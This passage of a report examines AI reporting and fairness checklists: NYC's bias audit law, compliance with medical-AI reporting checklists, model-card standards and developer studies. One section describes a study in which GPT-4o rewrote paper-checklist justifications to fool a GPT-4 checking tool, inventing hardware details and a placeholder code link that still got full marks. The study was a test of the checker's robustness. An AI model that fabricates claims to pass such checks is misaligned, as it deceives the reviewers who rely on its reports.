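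- monitor whether employers repeat their audits every year
- consult the technology office
- use interviews and demonstrations of tools in its investigations

The city declined to study why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the state auditors had found. Wright and colleagues had written in 2024 that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller's office concluded that the law allowed this and that the city rarely did it. If the office is right, the city could enforce the law more actively without changing it.

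### Changes in 2026

DCWP has had new leadership and more money since the period the state auditors examined. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes the first ten months of Commissioner Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The department has gained staff and a research and analytics division, and Levine's early priorities include decisions made by algorithms. The firm expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools.

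The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, published in October 2026, reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. That could help enforcement of Local Law 144, although the department also has to deal with hidden fees, subscriptions, personalised pricing and the like. A published count of the employers it had investigated without waiting for a complaint would be a useful sign of progress.

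In *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the New York City Council also ordered a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. If the study establishes how many employers use such tools, it could provide the number that Wright and colleagues needed to calculate a compliance rate.

### Matching repairs to failures

Better enforcement would fix only some of the law's problems. Employer A in the pooling example could answer every question truthfully, publish on time and pass the strictest inspection, and its audit would still show a ratio of 1. The researchers and auditors who studied the law have proposed changes to different parts of it.

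| Where the failure lies | Example | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| The list of required results | A scoring tool looks fair at the median but not at the employer's cut-off | Report disparities at every level of the scores |
| Scope | An employer avoids an audit by giving the score slightly less weight | Cover any tool that gives applicants a simplified score or ranking, however the employer uses it |
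| Data and access | An auditor cannot tell whether the scores came from the tool | Give auditors access to the tool, and have regulators verify a random sample |
| Enforcement | The city cannot tell which employers should have published an audit | Require employers to register an audit with the city before using a tool |

The fixes depend on one another. A register would make missing audits easier to find, but an employer could still stay off it by deciding that the law did not cover its tool. A broader definition would bring in more employers but would also produce more poor audits if auditors still had to accept whatever data they received.

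Wright and colleagues also suggest that an improved law could set a minimum impact ratio. Employers would then face a consequence if a tool's ratio was too low, but they would also have a stronger reason to look for favourable data. The current rules let them limit an audit to a particular period if they explain why. Suppose a tool's ratio for women was 0.74, 0.78, 0.83 and 0.76 in the four quarters of a year. An employer that needed 0.8 might find a reason to audit only the third quarter. A minimum would therefore work better with a rule requiring audits to cover the whole past year, similar to the one Galdon Clavell and González Sendino recommend.

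Even if a tool's ratio is accurate, applicants can't compare it with the ratio for people deciding without a tool, because Local Law 144 does not require employers to publish that figure. A job seeker who avoids a program with a ratio of 0.75 might instead be assessed by a hiring manager whose ratio is 0.6.

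## How closely are reporting checklists for AI followed?

Many bias audits that employers published in New York lacked details the law required. Researchers and AI companies usually have more freedom over what to report, because most reporting checklists are voluntary. Reviewers who compared medical studies with these checklists found that authors nearly always explain what an AI system is for, but more often leave out which version they tested, how they dealt with bad data and whether anyone else can use the system.

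### How experts make a reporting checklist

CONSORT, a checklist for randomised trials, dates from 1996. In these trials, researchers assign participants to different treatments by chance, and readers need to know how they did this to judge the results. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (2020) introduced CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to CONSORT for trials of AI systems.

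The developers of CONSORT-AI drew up 29 candidate items from the research literature and consultations with experts. They then ran a Delphi survey, in which participants rate proposals over several rounds and can reconsider after seeing the group's answers. This one had two rounds and 103 participants. Next, 31 people met for two days to agree on the list, and 34 tried it out. Three of the resulting items, in plain words, are:

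- State which version of the AI the trial used.
- Describe how the researchers identified and handled poor or missing input data, such as a blurred scan.
- State whether and how other people can get access to the AI or its code.

A hospital could use the first item to check whether the product a company is selling is the one that the trial tested.

TRIPOD is a similar checklist for studies of prediction models, which estimate outcomes such as a patient's risk of dying or developing a disease. The original has 22 items, according to *Predictive modelling of clinically significant depressive symptoms after coronary artery bypass graft surgery*. The extended version, TRIPOD+AI, followed reviews of how well researchers had designed and reported machine learning models.

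Experts also revise the older checklists. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* describes a three-round survey of 317 people and a meeting of 30 experts, who added seven items, revised three and deleted one. The CONSORT-AI items build on the 2010 version of CONSORT.

### Trials of medical AI

*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) examined 65 trials from the two years after CONSORT-AI came out. The median trial met 90% of the checklist's 51 items, and the median for the 14 items about AI was 86%.

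A trial could score 90% (46 of the 51 items) without reporting the AI's version, its handling of poor data or its errors, and without giving access to its code or the full trial protocol. Other researchers would struggle to repeat that trial or even to tell which system it tested. Only 20% of the trials stated the version, and only 31% gave access to the full protocol.

Two newer reviews cover only the 14 AI items. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* (Zhong, Zhu and Huang, 2025) assessed 19 trials. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI for Medical Use* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) assessed 74 reports of trials, nearly all of which tested large language models.

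| AI item | Martindale and colleagues (65 trials) | Zhong and colleagues (19 trials) | Ko and colleagues (74 reports) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI produces | 100% | 79% | 95% |
| Version of the AI | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Which input data were acceptable | 74% | 26% | 4% |
| Handling of poor or missing data | 63% | 11% | 0% |
| Analysis of the AI's errors | 77% | 11% | 36% |
| Access to the AI or its code | 42% | 16% | 42% |
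| All 14 AI items | 86% (median trial) | 64% (median trial) | 49% (all applicable items combined) |

The reviewers scored the trials differently, which may explain some of the apparent decline in reporting in the table. Martindale and colleagues counted an item as met if it did not apply to a trial. Zhong and colleagues marked every item "yes" or "no", while Ko and colleagues left inapplicable items out of the calculation. Counting inapplicable items as met raises the percentage, much as counting the unassessed questions about the Cruise crash as met would have.

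Ko and colleagues also split each item into smaller questions and counted the item as reported only if a trial answered all that applied. For the version item, a report had to name the version and also give details such as whether it had changed during the trial. The 23% therefore excludes reports that named a version but left out other applicable details. When the reviewers gave partial credit instead, the average for describing how the researchers acquired and selected input data rose from 12% to 46%. The average for handling poor data rose only from 0% to 5%, so strict scoring does not explain why reporting on that item was so low.

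Some omissions begin when a trial is planned. Zhong and colleagues also assessed 21 trial protocols, the plans researchers write in advance, using a companion checklist called SPIRIT-AI. Only two protocols specified how the researchers would handle poor data, and only five described plans to analyse the AI's errors. Researchers who never planned an error analysis probably had none to report later. A reminder to complete the checklist when they submitted their paper could only have prompted them to admit that they had not done one.

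### When the items do not fit the AI

CONSORT-AI predates the common use of chatbots like ChatGPT. An AI that reads X-rays can reject an image below a certain resolution, but a poor input is harder to define when a patient types a question, because a clear question might still leave out a crucial symptom. Ko and colleagues suggest that researchers should at least specify things like the accepted languages, the information a question must contain and what users must not enter, such as details that identify a patient.

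An author can appear to satisfy the version item by writing "GPT-4", although OpenAI released several versions under that name and they performed differently. The system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, can also change the model's answers considerably. CONSORT-AI has no item for the system prompt, and only 20 of the 74 reports disclosed it.

CONSORT-AI also has no item for settings such as temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. Ko and colleagues cite a simulation in which researchers repeatedly gave GPT-4o four emergency medicine cases. When the model was given information from a physical examination, its leading diagnosis was right 100% of the time at a temperature of 0 but 89.4% at 1. Two trials could therefore report the same model version but test systems that behave differently.

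Reporting also depended on who used the AI. All 23 reports on tools for clinicians fully explained how the AI's output contributed to decisions or care, compared with six of the 38 on tools for patients and other laypeople. Patients have less medical knowledge to help them spot a bad answer, so readers particularly need to know what instructions the patients received.

### Prediction models

Adherence to reporting checklists seems lower in prediction studies. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (2026) covers 53 studies of models that predicted how COVID-19 patients would fare. On average, the studies met 34% of the checklist items. The 22 machine learning studies averaged 28%, and the 31 that used conventional statistics averaged 38%.

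The reviewers scored the machine learning studies against TRIPOD+AI and the others against the original TRIPOD, so the difference in scores between the two groups may partly come from the different checklists. TRIPOD+AI came out in 2024, and many of the COVID-19 researchers had probably finished their papers by then. The low scores show how much information is missing from the papers, but they are weak evidence that researchers ignored the checklist.

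*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* (2025), a review of 28 studies involving cancer patients, found higher average adherence to TRIPOD+AI, at 60%, with individual studies ranging from 48% to 73%. All 28 met the items on the title, objectives and limitations, among others. But adherence averaged only 23% for the items on handling poor data and on how people would interact with the model. Only seven studies explained how they dealt with class imbalance, where one outcome is much rarer than another. Readers need this explanation because if 5% of patients develop a problem, a model that always predicts "no problem" is right 95% of the time.

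### Few journals require the AI checklists

Only two of the 52 journals that published the trials that Martindale and colleagues reviewed required CONSORT-AI, and one more recommended it, while 28 required the general CONSORT checklist. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* (2026) found that 97 of 100 journals mentioned AI in their instructions to authors, but only one endorsed a reporting guideline specific to AI.

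Trials in journals that required the general checklist met a median of 92% of all CONSORT-AI items, compared with 82% in journals that required no checklist. The difference may arise because stricter journals attract more careful authors or edit papers more thoroughly. Both trials in journals that required CONSORT-AI scored 100%, but two trials are too few to show that the requirement worked.

A journal can also require a checklist without checking the answers. *SPIRIT-CONSORT-ELM* (2026) notes that journals endorsing reporting guidelines do not always have procedures for verifying that papers include the information the guidelines ask for. An editor might confirm only that the authors attached a completed form.

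### A language model that checked authors' answers

The AI conference NeurIPS requires authors to attach a checklist to each paper. The 2024 checklist had 15 questions on matters such as limitations, access to data and code, and computing resources. Authors answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and gave a short justification.

*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool offered to authors that used GPT-4 to compare their checklist answers with the text of their papers. Only the authors saw the tool's comments, which therefore could not influence the conference's decisions. The registration survey had 539 respondents, and the tool received 234 submissions of 184 different papers. It told every author to improve at least eight of the 15 answers.

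Afterwards, 63 people completed a final survey. About 70% found the tool useful, and the same share planned to change their paper or checklist. Of the 52 responses that described problems, 20 complained of inaccuracy and 14 of excessive strictness. For instance, the tool mistook a thought experiment for a real one and asked for more details of how it was run. People who completed the survey had started with similar expectations to those who did not, but the two groups may not have had equally good experiences.

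In 35 responses, authors described specific changes they would make. The most common, in 14 responses, was to write better justifications on the checklist. In six responses, authors planned to add details about their experiments, data or computing resources, and in two they planned to correct a wrong answer.

Authors submitted 40 of the papers more than once, which let the researchers compare the checklists. The authors had rewritten at least one justification for 39 of these papers and changed an answer for 22. More than half of the rewritten justifications were at least twice as long as before. The researchers did not compare the versions of each paper in the same way, so the longer justifications might describe real improvements to the papers or only explain what was already there.

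The researchers also tested whether someone could trick the tool. They had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications for all 234 submissions without changing the papers. It had three attempts and could use the tool's feedback after each one. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications were invented, but the tool gave them full marks. One described hardware that appeared nowhere in the paper, and another gave a placeholder web address as the location of the code.

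The tool had the paper's text, so it could have detected that the hardware details were missing, but it could not open links. A better checker could require a supporting quote from the paper for each justification and test whether each link leads to working code. Today's models are much more capable than GPT-4 and might catch more fabrications, but they would still need access to the code to check claims about it.

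### Reports on the most capable models

Most leading AI developers publish a report about each major model, often called a model card or system card. These reports include tests of whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for what the reports should disclose about those tests that are benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks). They drafted it from an earlier checklist and problems they saw in recent reports, then revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

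STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

- the threat that the test is relevant to
- how the test's creators wrote and graded it
- how the testers tried to get the model to perform at its best
- the model's results
- a comparison, usually with human experts
- what the company concluded

A report gets one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. For example, a report that compares a model with human experts gets half a point if it states how many experts took the test and what their qualifications were. It gets a full point if it also explains how the company or the test's creators recruited them. Reviewers score the first five groups separately for each test, and the last group once for the whole report. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion.

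Information has to be in the report itself to count, even if the test's creators have published it elsewhere. This is convenient for readers, but a low score therefore does not always indicate secrecy. A company can still get credit when it withholds dangerous details if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and the report includes a statement from that body.

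In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory knowledge, but only 8 of 22 for another. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

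Between them, the three reports at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, so each company could improve considerably by copying the others. None met the other seven. For example, none gave a sample question from a test, fully described how the testers prompted the model, or specified what results would have changed the company's conclusion about risk.

All three reviewers had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that other people could reasonably disagree with some of their scores. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them. They chose reports that were unusually detailed for spring 2025, so other companies' reports may well have been worse. The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed and have since released newer models, so the scores do not show whether the companies follow STREAM now.

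Gaps are also common in reports of ordinary benchmark results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) presents a tool that monitors 101,843 results from 5,816 models. According to the project's website, *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, 78% of results are missing at least one applicable detail of the test setup. The most common omissions are output length and the settings that control text generation.

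### Complete reports of poor systems

Suppose researchers test software that highlights suspicious growths during a colonoscopy, and doctors find growths in 30% of patients both with and without it. The researchers' paper can still meet all 51 CONSORT-AI items if it reports the software version, the errors, the unusable images and everything else on the checklist, even though the software made no difference to how often doctors found growths.

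McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can also meet their standard, STREAM, even if the tests it describes are badly flawed, as long as readers have enough information to see the flaws. They warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. A score also depends on what the company writes, so a company that invents a result could score as well as an honest one.

Zhong and colleagues found that trials with positive results did not report any of the 14 items significantly more often than trials with negative results. They compared only 11 positive trials with eight negative ones, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, the finding gives buyers no reason to treat a complete report as a sign that the AI works.

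A poorly reported model may still be good. Most of the COVID-19 models had moderate to excellent predictive performance, although the studies met only about a third of the reporting items. But these performance figures come from the same incompletely reported studies. A reader who cannot tell how the researchers chose their patients or dealt with missing data has little basis for predicting how well the model would work elsewhere.

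Good reporting lets readers find problems that the authors missed or did not emphasise. OpenAI's report on o3 stated that a virology test used questions with a single correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59% on this version. A reader who knew the format could suspect that the models tied because the test was too easy to separate them, rather than because they knew equally much about virology. SecureBio, which created the test, later used a harder version in which models had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

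The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see progress but not how the model compared with people. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and possibly level on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of the virology test, but it gives readers a much better idea of what the model could do.

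Leaving out even one number can mislead readers. Suppose an AI checks scans from 200 people who have a disease. It cannot read 30 of the scans, and it detects the disease in 153 of the other 170. The researchers could truthfully report that it detected 90% of cases in readable scans. If they also reported the 30 unreadable scans, readers could work out that it detected only 76.5% of all cases. A hospital with old scanners would need the second figure because its scans may be harder to read.

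## Does using a checklist change how people build AI?

If companies that use a fairness checklist receive fewer complaints about their AI than companies that don't, the checklist might be the reason, but careful companies might also be more likely to adopt one. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to know what the same companies would have done without the checklist. They can't observe that, so they need a good substitute.

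It is hard to measure a checklist's effect by comparing a team's work before and after adopting it, because other things usually change at the same time. For example, the researchers who rebuilt RIOT's emotion-recognition model with the Fraunhofer catalogue also made it much larger, and no second team rebuilt it without the catalogue. A stronger design is to give the checklist to randomly chosen teams and compare them with the rest. With enough teams, the two groups will be similar on average in skill, budget and concern about fairness. Researchers should assign whole teams rather than individual engineers, because an engineer with the checklist would probably discuss it with colleagues.

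The answer also depends on what researchers measure. A checklist could help engineers notice more problems without getting them to fix any. People can also change their behaviour without improving the AI, as the New York employers did when they responded to the bias audit law by avoiding hiring tools.

### What developers wanted from a checklist

In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to design a fairness checklist. They interviewed 14 of the practitioners and held workshops with 38, and some did both. Workshop participants marked which items would be easy or hard for their teams and suggested changes.

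Many participants said fairness work depended on whoever happened to care about it. Engineers noticed problems by chance and discussed them with people who sat nearby. One participant described having to be "this annoying squeaky wheel". People who raised concerns risked delaying a product, and some worried about their careers.

Participants hoped a checklist would make raising a concern an ordinary part of the job. One had seen this happen with accessibility for disabled users at a company where teams used to release products despite known problems. After the company introduced formal checks, teams began to hold those products back. Participants also wanted examples and templates, freedom to adapt the items, and questions timed for when a team was already pausing to make a decision.

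Participants mainly feared box-ticking. One recalled people who thought completing a security checklist meant their software was secure: "And they were not good." Others expected teams to game any item with a numerical target. But participants also thought managers would take fairness more seriously if it was one of the measures they used to judge performance. One suggested showing a vice-president a quarterly list that rated each product manager green, yellow or red. The list would get the vice-president's attention, but it would also give every manager a reason to seek a green rating with as little work as possible.

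The finished checklist covers six stages, from the first idea for a system to changes after release. Teams are expected to define their own fairness criteria, and the checklist has no set thresholds. This makes it harder to manipulate a metric in order to pass, but a team in a hurry could choose criteria that its system already meets.

Madaio and colleagues did not measure whether the checklist made any system fairer, though they planned to try it with teams later. They recruited people through social media, mailing lists and personal contacts, so they probably attracted practitioners who were unusually interested in fairness. Their study is good evidence of what those people wanted, but a checklist might work differently in a team where nobody cares about fairness.

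In a follow-up study, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations how they would adapt the checklist to their own work. Three had already used it. Adapting it involved planning, coordinating and persuading colleagues, which employers tended to value less than technical work. Skipping this work can cause problems. The researchers cite a team that customised a form for describing one dataset and reused it for another that seemed similar, but the form lacked sections that turned out to be crucial for the new dataset.

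### Fairness toolkits and "checkbox culture"

A fairness toolkit is software that calculates measures of fairness, such as the difference in error rates between groups, and can adjust a model to improve them. A developer can use it like a checklist by running every measure and stopping when the numbers look acceptable.

Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, observed 30 practitioners as they planned machine learning models. Ten had no practical experience with fairness measures. These ten first worked on predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and did not think unprompted about whether their model's results would be fair. After a tutorial on one of two fairness toolkits, they worked on predicting how much people would use medical services, and began to discuss unfair results and how to reduce them.

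The toolkit or the interview itself could have caused this change, because the participants had just spent part of the interview answering questions about fairness and harm. One said that this discussion had changed their view more than the toolkit had. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed another group that had the discussion but not the tutorial.

Six of the ten beginners, four of the nine people with some experience and two of the 11 with a lot of experience trusted the toolkits too much. They ran all the measures without considering which ones suited the task, or accepted a model because it reached certain values. One participant said, "Fairness for many companies is just a small checkbox". More experienced participants were generally more critical, but they also differed in their training and contact with experts, so experience alone may not explain the pattern.

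Balayn and colleagues found no evidence that the toolkits affected how people thought about wider harms. In the second task, an insurance company wanted to use the predictions to help set its prices. A toolkit could show whether the predictions were equally accurate for men and women, but not whether the insurer should charge people more because they were likely to need care.

Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) attribute much of the misuse of fairness toolkits they found to how little time organisations allow for fairness work. For *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, they watched 11 practitioners use two toolkits for the first time and surveyed 56 others, only 21 of whom finished the survey. A longer checklist would probably increase misuse unless managers gave people time to complete it.

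### Missing incentives

Even a developer who finds a serious problem may have little reason or power to fix it. Several of the people Balayn and colleagues interviewed worked on harms as volunteers within their companies. Few could name anyone clearly responsible for the issue, and the people who had requested a model usually decided whether to release it. When one participant said in an interview that a company should recommend music worth listening to, the manager replied that these were idealistic thoughts and that the company was all about revenue.

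Mothilal, Guha and Ahmed (2024), in *Towards a Non-Ideal Methodological Framework for Responsible ML*, interviewed 22 technical practitioners and found that motivation, institutions and resources limited what the practitioners did. A checklist can help with some of these limits, such as by naming the person who must approve a release. But that person has the authority to refuse only if the company's leaders grant it.

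The effect of a checklist also depends on what a team already does. *Harmful Impacts of ML* (Balayn, 2025) found no common standard in developers' concerns and practices. An item that asks a team to test its models on different groups may add little if the team already does so, but could greatly change the work of a team that has never considered it. An average effect across all teams could hide this difference.

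### Does reading a code of ethics change decisions?

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) intends its code of ethics to guide decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether it does. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just become lead developer at an invented company. About half, chosen at random, read a short version of the code and had a link to the full text. The rest read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

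Everyone then responded to 11 scenarios about topics such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. For each, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any scenario, among either students or professionals. The result was the same when they excluded two students who had not spent enough time on the pages containing the code.

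One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars pollute less when it detected an official test. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics (43%) were willing to write test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not (38%). Among students, five of the 29 who had seen it (17%) were willing, compared with seven of the 34 who had not (21%).

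These groups were too small to rule out a useful effect. For the professionals, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 13 percentage points to a rise of about 24. A code that stopped one developer in ten from writing such software would be worth having, but this experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size. The comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards, which may have made the two groups' answers more alike.

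Nineteen students recognised the Volkswagen story, and none of them would have written the software. McNamara and colleagues suggest that examples from the news might influence developers more than a code of ethics does. This is plausible, but students were not randomly assigned to know the story, and those who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about checklists. A code sets out general principles, and the participants could forget them by the time they reached the fifth scenario. Someone using a checklist has to answer a specific question about the decision at hand, usually in writing. On the other hand, the participants had no deadline and no manager who wanted the product released, so even a large effect might not have carried over to their jobs.

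### Does a documentation sheet help engineers notice problems?

A datasheet answers a standard list of questions about where a dataset came from, what it contains and how people should use it. In the doctoral dissertation *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) tested whether reading a datasheet helps engineers notice ethical problems. The experiment appeared as a separate paper in 2021.

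Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers and students a task for a fictional chain of jewellery shops. The chain wanted to detect faces on its security cameras, and later to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Participants received 171 photographs of faces to consider as training data. About 71% showed men and 89% showed people who appeared to be white, so a model trained on them might make more mistakes with women and people who are not white. The people in the photographs may also not have agreed to this use.

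Boyd randomly chose 11 participants to receive a datasheet as well. Everyone had about 25 minutes to explore the material and make a plan while thinking aloud. Boyd then interviewed them about the plan and eventually asked directly whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

| When the participant first mentioned an ethical issue | With a datasheet | Without a datasheet |
|---|---|---|
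| While working on the task | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

The result is encouraging but uncertain. If the datasheet made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. One person in the datasheet group never read it, and was the only participant who mentioned no issue at all. Four of the seven who raised an issue while working did so as they read the datasheet, which makes it more likely that the datasheet helped.

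The direct question may be even more relevant to checklists. Eight participants had not mentioned an ethical issue by the time Boyd asked it, and seven of them then named one. Some may have noticed the issue earlier but thought it was not part of the task. A checklist item could make clear that it is. However, Boyd asked everyone the direct question, so the experiment cannot show how many would have raised an issue later without it.

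Participants' comments as they thought aloud also showed how individual entries affected them. One participant joked about not caring while reading much of the datasheet, then reached a question about whether anyone had analysed the effects on the people in the photographs. The answer was no, and the participant said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". Here, an honest "no" was more useful than a reassuring answer would have been. Another participant was partly reassured just because the datasheet existed, taking it as a sign that someone had already discussed the concerns.

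Participants who noticed the same risk made different decisions. One doubted that catching a thief was worth the danger of calling the police on an innocent customer. Another thought it would be worse to miss a thief than to flag an innocent person. Both would answer "yes" to a checklist item such as "Have you considered false alarms?"

Boyd ran the sessions in July 2020, when news of the protests after the murder of George Floyd may have made participants more alert to race and policing. Boyd also wrote the datasheet to acknowledge that the photographs were mostly of white people and men, a fact that a company might leave out.

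None of these studies of developers measured harm after deployment. The two experiments recorded what people said or chose in a single session, and the other studies relied mainly on interviews, workshops and short exercises. The randomised trial that Kim and colleagues proposed for their assessment method would come closer to measuring such harm.

### The comparison with surgery

AI researchers often look to surgery for evidence that checklists work. Madaio and colleagues showed a surgical checklist to their interviewees and mention an earlier AI ethics checklist inspired by the surgeon Atul Gawande's work on medical checklists. AI has no equivalent of the large surgical studies that counted deaths and complications.

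In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues introduced a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. Surgical teams confirmed details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation at three points, from before the anaesthetic until the patient left the operating room. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues studied 101 hospitals in the province, which had required hospitals to report their checklist use publicly.

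| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before the checklist | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Operations after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |
| Statistically significant? | Yes, for both | No, for either |

The Ontario rates are adjusted for differences between patients. The 95% confidence interval for deaths in Ontario runs from a 20% reduction in the odds to a 3% increase. This is consistent with a modest benefit, but it rules out a fall close to the one in the eight hospitals, where deaths fell by almost half.

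One possible explanation is that Ontario's death rate was already about half that of the eight hospitals, which left less room for improvement. The way the checklist was introduced may also have mattered. The eight hospitals had volunteered for a research project, and local teams trained the staff and watched how they used the checklist. Urbach and colleagues suggested that a checklist might work better with intensive team training or closer monitoring. Ontario's hospitals reported very high compliance, but a nurse can tick every box after the surgeon has left the room, and the surgeon Lucian Leape argued in an accompanying editorial that many teams had probably not really used the checklist.

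The study designs could also explain part of the difference. Both studies compared results before and after hospitals adopted the checklist, without randomly assigning some hospitals to adopt it later. In the eight hospitals, other improvements during the project could have made the checklist look more effective than it was.

Research on how people use checklists supports the explanations about training and quality of use. Madaio and colleagues cite studies in which surgical checklists worked better when staff had helped to design them and when the items matched people's roles. Nurses also felt more able to raise safety concerns, and surgeons were more likely to listen. The AI practitioners wanted something similar for colleagues who worried about being labelled troublemakers. In aviation, pilots sometimes skipped or combined items that seemed redundant, and so missed critical actions.

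Surgery is an imperfect comparison for AI in other ways too. A surgical team can confirm in seconds that it has the right patient, and nobody disputes that it should, whereas an AI team may spend months deciding what would make its system fair and still disagree. Madaio and colleagues think structural engineering may be a better model, because its checklists ensure that the relevant people have met and discussed risks, including some that nobody could have listed in advance. But little research has examined whether those checklists work, perhaps because construction projects are so long and varied.

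The number of cases is another obstacle. A hospital performs thousands of operations a year and can count deaths within a month. Suppose 4% of AI systems cause a serious incident in their first year and a checklist would halve this. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, researchers would need about 1,140 systems with the checklist and 1,140 without it. They would also need a reliable way to find the incidents, which companies often don't detect.

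Researchers could study fewer systems if they measured something that every system has, such as the difference in error rates between groups of users. They could run the same tests on all the systems before release. The results would show whether the checklist had changed the AI itself as well as its documentation, although a smaller difference in error rates would not guarantee less harm.
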